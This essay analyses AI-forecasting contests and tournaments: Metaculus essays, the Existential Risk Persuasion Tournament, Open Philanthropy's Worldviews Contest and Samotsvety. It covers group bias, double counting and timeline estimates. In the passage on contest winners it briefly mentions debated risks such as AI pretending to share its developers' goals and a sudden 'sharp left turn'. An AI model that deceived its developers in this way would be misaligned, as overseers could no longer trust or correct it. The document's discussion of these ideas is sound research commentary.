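Participants could change their forecasts at every stage. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. On questions too distant to score, participants could earn money by predicting what the others would forecast. The organisers also rewarded persuasive rationales, which gave participants a financial reason to explain their forecasts well. Metaculus' accuracy prizes had never offered this incentive.

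The two groups finished far apart, and furthest apart on AI:

| Risk by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity within five years | 4% | 8% |

The median AI expert thought an AI catastrophe almost six times as likely as the median superforecaster did. The ratio was two for a nuclear catastrophe. Months of debate barely narrowed the gaps, and the organisers regarded this as one of the tournament's main puzzles.

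One possible explanation is that many participants had already heard the other side's main arguments, so hearing them again, however clearly, would add little evidence. The long-range questions also gave forecasters no feedback that might have changed their minds. And people can fully explain the broad judgements their forecasts depend on and still disagree, for example about how much to trust a long chain of theoretical argument about technology that doesn't exist yet.

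The tournament's result is discouraging for anyone who hoped that fortified essays would bring forecasters closer together, because its participants could exchange arguments for months, while an essay's readers can't even ask questions. But the participants were unusually well informed and had publicly committed to numbers before the debate began, so a newcomer reading a first essay on takeoff might be much easier to persuade. The tournament also left a record that others could use. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of spending on AI training with the inputs of a separate model of AI timelines, so the model's users can substitute the forecasters' numbers and see what changes.

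Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its account of the tournament, calling the results the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. It made the award alongside its AI Worldviews Contest, which had attracted 135 submissions and also rewarded essays for changing the judges' minds. In the comments on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, one of the organisers said the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", so experienced readers can evidently think an argument deserves a large prize without changing their forecasts much.

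Arguments can easily sway readers whose opinions are less fixed, and not always towards the truth. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions, with or without arguments written by a language model. In one set of questions, correct answers averaged 4.1 without an argument and 2.7 when people read an argument against them. Arguments for wrong answers raised their average rating from 2.3 to 2.8. Even arguments for correct answers slightly lowered their ratings, perhaps because defending something obvious makes it look doubtful. The experiment didn't involve forecasts, but it shows why changing readers' minds is a poor measure of how good an explanation is.

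### What did readers get from the essays?

Nobody appears to have measured how fortified essays affected their readers. Metaculus wanted the essays to help decision-makers understand forecasts and judge how much weight to give them, but it doesn't seem to have published any test of whether they did.

The indirect evidence is mixed. The inconsistency Hobbhahn described lasted for years, which suggests the essay had little effect on the forecasts. However, most forecasters may never have read it.

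Erdil's openness helped some readers disagree precisely. In the comments on the LessWrong version of Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, one reader argued that a different growth model, in which AI workers make up for slowing population growth, had a stronger theoretical basis. Another replied that AI would more likely bring one more phase of steady growth, lasting some number of doublings before diminishing returns set in. They could argue about the assumption on which the forecast most depends because Erdil had spelled it out. They couldn't have done this from a bare 14% on a question page. But we can't tell from a few comments what the typical reader learned.

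An experiment could test whether the essays made the reasoning more transparent, using a design like that of *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). That study gave people predictions from an AI model, either alone or with explanations that ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. It measured how often people followed the prediction, how accurate their decisions were, and whether their confidence matched their accuracy. Metaculus could give one group of readers a community prediction, a second group the same prediction with a neutral explanation, and a third group a full fortified essay. On questions that resolve within a year, it could compare the readers' own forecasts with the outcomes. It could also change one premise and ask readers how far the conclusion should move, which would test whether they had understood the reasoning or only remembered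 the number.

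## Did the essays mainly repeat the views of forecasters worried about AI risk?

An essayist can lay out every step of an argument and still add nothing to what a group of like-minded people already believed. Metaculus, its contest and the forums that carried the winning essays all belong to a fairly small world, in which many people think advanced AI could be catastrophic. A critic could therefore call the contest amplification, meaning that it gave one group's view more reach or apparent support without adding independent evidence. The charge breaks down into four claims:

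- Metaculus framed the contest in a way that favoured such views.
- The entrants already held them.
- The judges rewarded them.
- The essays and the forecasts fed each other, so that readers counted one group's opinion twice.

### What Metaculus asked for, and whom it promised to reach

Metaculus suggested seven topics, two of which came from the field of AI risk. One was to estimate how much of the AI field would end up working on safety. The other was to turn disagreements into testable predictions, using a recent series of debates published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. The remaining five topics were computing power, algorithms, automation, the limits of deep learning, and what would happen if chips improved more slowly.

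The wording of the questions didn't push writers towards alarming answers. Metaculus asked whether more computing power would be enough for human-level performance and added, "If not, why not?" It also asked for an argument that an automation milestone "may or may not happen this century".

The questions covered a much narrower range than the acceptable answers did. None of the seven topics concerned harm from the AI systems of 2022, such as police arresting the wrong person because of faulty facial recognition. Writers could pick their own topics, but relevance to the theme counted for a third of the mark, so an essay on facial recognition would have been at a disadvantage.

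The prize was named after Hubert Dreyfus, who spent decades arguing that AI researchers promised too much. Metaculus called his analyses "incisive and prescient". This is mild evidence that the contest wasn't meant only to repeat worries about AI risk, since an organiser who wanted that would probably not have chosen him. But a name is easy to choose, and this one didn't affect how the essays were marked.

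The audience Metaculus promised entrants is better evidence that the essays mainly repeated the views of forecasters worried about AI risk. In its FAQ for entrants, Metaculus said it would share the essays with a community "focused on risks posed by AI". The winning essays were to appear on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity. Metaculus also planned to announce the winners on LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers post.

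Metaculus wanted essays at about the level of *Scientific American* but didn't promise to reach that magazine's kind of reader. People who had never thought about transformative AI were unlikely to come across the results, so the contest gave the essays extra reach mainly among people who already took the subject seriously. That kind of reach is effective for repeating a group's own conclusions back to it but does little to persuade outsiders.

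### The winners disagreed, but about the same things

Nobody seems to have asked the entrants what they believed before they started writing, so the essays are the best evidence. People who worry about AI risk disagree a lot with one another, but they commonly believe that AI will transform the world soon, that takeoff will be fast, and that advanced AI is dangerous unless someone makes it safe.

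| Essay | Transformation soon? | Fast takeoff? | Dangerous by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hyperbolic takeoff* | Assumes a much richer world before AGI | Yes, about three months | Not argued |
| *Phase transitions and AGI* | Doubts it | Not argued | Not argued |
| *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* | Leaves it open | Warns that it could happen | Not argued |
| steven0461's scenarios | Supposes it doesn't happen by 2050 | Not argued | Not argued |
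| *Will transformative AI come with a bang?* | Uses the crowd's dates | Finds mild evidence against it | Treats alignment as important either way |
| *AI safety and timelines* (not a winner) | Yes, AGI before 2037 | Yes, within months | Assumes it |

Only *AI safety and timelines* combines all three beliefs. Its author opened by assuming that advanced AI is dangerous by default, so a reader who rejects that assumption can accept every forecast in the essay without being alarmed. If all the entries had been like this one, it would be hard to deny that they mainly repeated the views of forecasters worried about AI risk.

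The winners' conclusions don't fit it nearly as well, since three of the five essays question or set aside one of these beliefs.

However, people who disagree about dates can still share assumptions about what matters. All five winners assumed that the arrival of transformative AI was the thing to forecast. For example, steven0461 tried to explain why it might not have arrived by 2050. A writer from outside this community might have treated its absence as normal and tried to explain why it might arrive. None of the winners argued that "transformative AI" is the wrong category, or that forecasting it does little good.

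People who write about the same subject can also disagree about what to do about it. Hobbhahn went on to work on AI safety, and Erdil on automating all work.

So the entrants shared an agenda more than they shared conclusions. This applies only to the essays in the table, about a quarter of the entries. The rest might have been more uniform or more varied.

### Did the judges reward agreement?

The judges don't all seem to have been worried about AI risk, though their identities are uncertain. One was probably the safety researcher Owain Evans, but another was probably Tamay Besiroglu, who by 2025 rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion.

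If exactly ten of 20 entries took the worried line and the judges ignored this when choosing, the chance that all five winners would come from those ten is only 1.6%, so that outcome would have been suspicious. The actual result was not close to this, but five winners are too few to rule out a mild preference, and how to interpret the result also depends on what the losing entries argued. Metaculus published every entry that its moderators accepted, so a researcher could classify them by conclusion and compare the winners with the losers, but nobody appears to have done so.

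Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest shows that an organisation worried about AI risk can reward people who disagree with it. The funder had already given large sums to reduce that risk. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 entries, and five of the six have titles that give a reason to worry less or to expect AI later.

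Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for arguing that investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. They reasoned that people who expected AI to make them enormously rich or kill them would save less, which would push up interest rates, but rates weren't high. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI's abilities that safety methods wouldn't keep up with. Among the other winners, David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that AI would by default only pretend to share its developers' goals, and Michael Cohen argued that AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe.

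Open Philanthropy had asked for the best challenges to its own view, so it naturally got sceptical winners. Some readers mistakenly took the awards as a sign that it had become less worried. Schukraft explained that the judges had sometimes liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

Metaculus, by contrast, had asked for a synthesis of existing forecasts. An essay that starts from the crowd's forecasts will tend to reach similar conclusions, unless the writer finds a contradiction in those forecasts, as Hobbhahn did. The instructions therefore made agreement easier, even though the judges may not have favoured it.

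Even the sceptics in Open Philanthropy's contest were answering questions set by people worried about AI risk. Deceptive AI and the sharp left turn are ideas from AI safety debates, and an essay rebutting them could win a prize only if the judges already thought those ideas mattered. So neither contest shows much about how people would describe the future of AI if someone else had set the questions.

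### Who forecasts on Metaculus?

Several essayists used the crowd's forecasts as evidence, so the charge also depends on who is in the crowd. Orr (2025), in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, notes that Metaculus doesn't collect demographic data on its forecasters and puts their number at about 15,000. Metaculus has surveyed its users, and christian (2023) posted the results of one survey in *Sharing Metaculus Community Survey Results*. But a voluntary survey covers only the people who choose to answer, and they may not be the ones who forecast on AGI.

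Participation is very uneven. Orr analysed 401 forecasts that 39 people made in a COVID-19 tournament on Metaculus. They averaged about ten forecasts each, but the median was only three, so a few enthusiasts made most of the forecasts.

The community prediction counts each forecaster once but gives recent forecasts much more weight, so enthusiasts have more influence because they update often. The newest 55 or so of 1,700 forecasters hold half of the total weight. The AGI date that newspapers quote is therefore largely the opinion of the last few dozen people to enter or change a forecast, who probably follow AI news closely.

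The site's origins also tie it to people who worry about AI. In an interview with Filan (2025), Aguirre said that he started Metaculus at the same time as the Future of Life Institute, partly to serve the institute. He now runs the institute, which still calls for a pause in AGI development. He is probably the user Anthony who opened the low-bar AGI question.

Some of the money came from related sources. An effective altruism fund gave Metaculus $300,000 in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had commissioned the forecasts in the tournament behind the contest. According to *Forecasting Our World in Data*, Metaculus also received a grant in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year. This grant paid for questions about broad measures of human progress rather than AI risk in particular.

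These ties don't show what anyone forecast. Aguirre told Filan that Metaculus had been of "surprisingly little" use to the institute, and that he had found more value in turning a vague worry into a precise question than in the resulting probabilities. It therefore seems unlikely that he built Metaculus to produce convenient forecasts, though his comments do suggest that his influence would show up in which questions people ask.

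RAND's Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that participants on forecasting platforms may lean towards particular kinds of technologist. Superforecasters, the usual alternative, aren't representative of the world's population either. According to *ForecastBench* (2024), earlier research found that 83% of them were men and 74% were US citizens, with an average age of 40.

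### Ten times less worried than Samotsvety

Metaculus's forecasts of AI risk were much lower than those of one group worried about it, which suggests that the site didn't simply reflect such views. Samotsvety (2022), a small group of forecasters with strong track records, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%. Readers pointed out that the corresponding Metaculus figure was only 2% to 2.5%. The forecasts differed even though the two groups overlapped. Eli Lifland, who co-founded Samotsvety, ranked tenth on a Metaculus leaderboard at the time.

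The two figures describe different events. The Metaculus estimate came from a series of questions about disasters that kill a large share of humanity, and AI could take control without causing such a disaster. But for this difference to explain the whole gap, Samotsvety's forecasters would have to believe that only about one AI takeover in ten would cause one.

Metaculus' scoring may explain some of it. If humanity dies out, no forecaster will lose points for having given extinction a low probability, so a forecaster who cared only about points would enter the lowest probability the site accepts.

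Lifland gave two reasons for putting little weight on Metaculus' AI forecasts. The site rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions, and anybody can join. He guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting on AI there had put in as much effort as reading a long report on AI risk by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. If that's right, most of the crowd had not studied the main case for worrying. They could still have picked up its conclusions second-hand, but they were unlikely to all be convinced of them.

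Samotsvety also checked its own forecasts for group bias. It recalculated each one using only the five members who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining:

| Question | All 11 members | Those five members |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
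| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% |

The members from outside effective altruism were slightly more confident that AGI and transformative AI would arrive this century, but much less worried about the consequences. Their takeover forecast was 14%, compared with 25% for the whole group, so the six members from inside the movement must have averaged somewhere around 40%. The exact figure can't be recovered because Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers before averaging. Eleven people are a tiny sample, and their individual answers ran from 3% to 91.5%, but the pattern suggests that membership of this community is more closely linked to beliefs about AI's dangers than to beliefs about when it will arrive.

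This criticism applies less to the Metaculus essays, because the winners wrote mostly about dates and growth. It applies more to *AI safety and timelines*, which was mainly about danger. But that essay's estimate of a 4% chance of near or total extinction from AI was a sixth of Samotsvety's takeover forecast. The estimate was also close to the AI experts' median in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, though far above the superforecasters' median.

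### The crowd's dates were ordinary in 2022

When the essayists were writing, the Metaculus crowd's median forecast for high-bar AGI was 2057. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. The definitions differ, and the Metaculus one is probably easier to satisfy. Even so, the essayists weren't relying on dates that the wider field would have found bizarre.

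A gap has since opened between the crowd's high-bar median, now 2030, and the much later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

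The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' even-odds date to about 2057, 27 years later than the Metaculus crowd's.

Part of this gap comes from differing definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changing the question moved the median by 69 years among the same kind of respondents, far more than the 27 years between the Metaculus crowd and the 2026 panel. The rest may reflect who is answering.

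The panel took transformative AI seriously, though. The experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking at least as high as agriculture on a scale of technological importance by 2040, and the superforecasters gave it about 32%. Metaculus had set roughly the same bar for transformative AI, so its contest was about something that a broad panel now considers quite possible within 14 years.

People who expect AI to have a large effect don't necessarily expect a bad one. About 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

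A more varied panel isn't necessarily more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic. The panel had expected most of the year's progress to take much longer than it did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same panel, found that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. If progress continues like this, the Metaculus crowd's dates could prove more accurate, even if the crowd is less representative.

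### How one opinion becomes two

Double counting means treating a repeated opinion as separate evidence. For example, a reader might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, then learn that the Metaculus crowd thinks it much more likely and triple the odds, which raises the probability to 25%. If the reader then finds an essay that reaches the same conclusion and triples the odds again, the probability rises to 50%. But if the essayist got the date from the crowd, the reader should have stayed at 25%.

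*AI safety and timelines* could easily repeat the views of forecasters worried about AI risk, since it predicted AGI before 2037 when the crowd's median was 2037, and used other crowd forecasts as premises. Erdil's phase-transition essay is much less likely to do this because its main evidence is economic history that Hanson had compiled. Hobbhahn used only the crowd's numbers but added new information by making a logical point about them that the crowd had apparently missed.

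The crowd itself may contain fewer separate opinions than it seems to. If the errors of *N* forecasters all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is as reliable as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. However large *N* gets, this can't exceed 1/*r*. According to Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. At those values, 1,700 people are worth between three and ten independent ones. The formula applies to an average, whereas Metaculus uses a weighted median, and some of the correlation arises simply because the same surprising event catches everyone out. But it shows why adding another thousand people from the same forums would hardly improve a forecast.

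Outside the contest, there are clearer examples of opinions that are less independent than they look. Most of Samotsvety's members read or skimmed Carlsmith's report on AI risk, and the group discussed it section by section for several weeks. Lifland then advised readers to give the most weight to individual thinkers such as Carlsmith and Cotra, and the next most to Samotsvety. Samotsvety's estimate may already reflect Carlsmith's report, so averaging the two partly counts Carlsmith twice.

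Sarma and colleagues face the same difficulty. They argue that predicted AGI dates have moved earlier across several independent methods, including surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power, and that this consistency makes the shift more credible. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar errors. If the warning is right, the methods are less independent than the argument requires.

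Forecasts can also shape the priorities of the people who make them. Aguirre told Filan that a Metaculus AGI date of 2030 rather than 2035 makes a big difference to what AI safety people think about. Some of those people presumably forecast on the question too, and people in the field may feel more certain than they should if they plan around a date they helped to forecast.

### What would show that the essays did it?

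If the crowd's forecast moved towards an essay's conclusion soon after publication, that would be a sign of feedback. A few readers could cause this, because recent predictions carry so much of the weight in the crowd's forecast.

Spiro's study of a different influence offers a way to test for it. Spiro wanted to know whether the launch of ChatGPT had pulled Metaculus forecasts towards the answers that language models give. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch, and compared each question's forecast from before November 2022 with its forecast from after February 2023. Adapted to essays, the equation would be

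change in forecast = *a* + *b* × (outcome − old forecast) + *c* × (essay's forecast − old forecast).

Here *b* measures how far the crowd moved towards the actual outcome, as it should when news comes in, and *c* measures the essay's remaining influence. A *c* of 0.1 would mean that the crowd had moved a tenth of the way to the essayist's forecast for reasons the outcome doesn't explain.

Spiro found that the forecasts moved in the language models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. After Spiro allowed for the outcomes, the remaining pull toward the models was only 0.023, which chance could easily explain.

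The contest essays would be much harder to test. Most of the questions they cite are still open, so their outcomes are unknown. A researcher could compare the cited questions with similar ones that no essayist mentioned, but the essays cite too few. The contest had twenty-odd entries with at least three forecasts each, and many writers cited the same questions. Even with 179 questions, Spiro had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the data. Spiro suggested that about 500 questions would be enough, but by Spiro's own figures it would take about 1,300 to have an 80% chance.

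A shift in forecasts after an essay wouldn't prove double counting, because forecasters should respond to any new evidence in the essay. A shift would be suspicious if the essay mostly restated the crowd's own numbers, so a good test would compare forecasters' responses to *AI safety and timelines* and to Erdil's growth models.

Some of the necessary data exist. Metaculus keeps the history of each community prediction, and Spiro has downloaded these histories. But outsiders don't have a record of who read which essay and what those readers forecast before and afterwards. Metaculus may have this record, but doesn't seem to have published an analysis of it.

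The limited evidence doesn't suggest that the essays had a strong effect on the crowd's forecasts. In the contest's last weeks, the crowd shortened its forecast of the time from low-bar AGI to superintelligence, although Hobbhahn's essay gave forecasters a reason to lengthen it. It isn't clear how many of them could have read the essay by then, so this one change can't rule out an influence on other questions.
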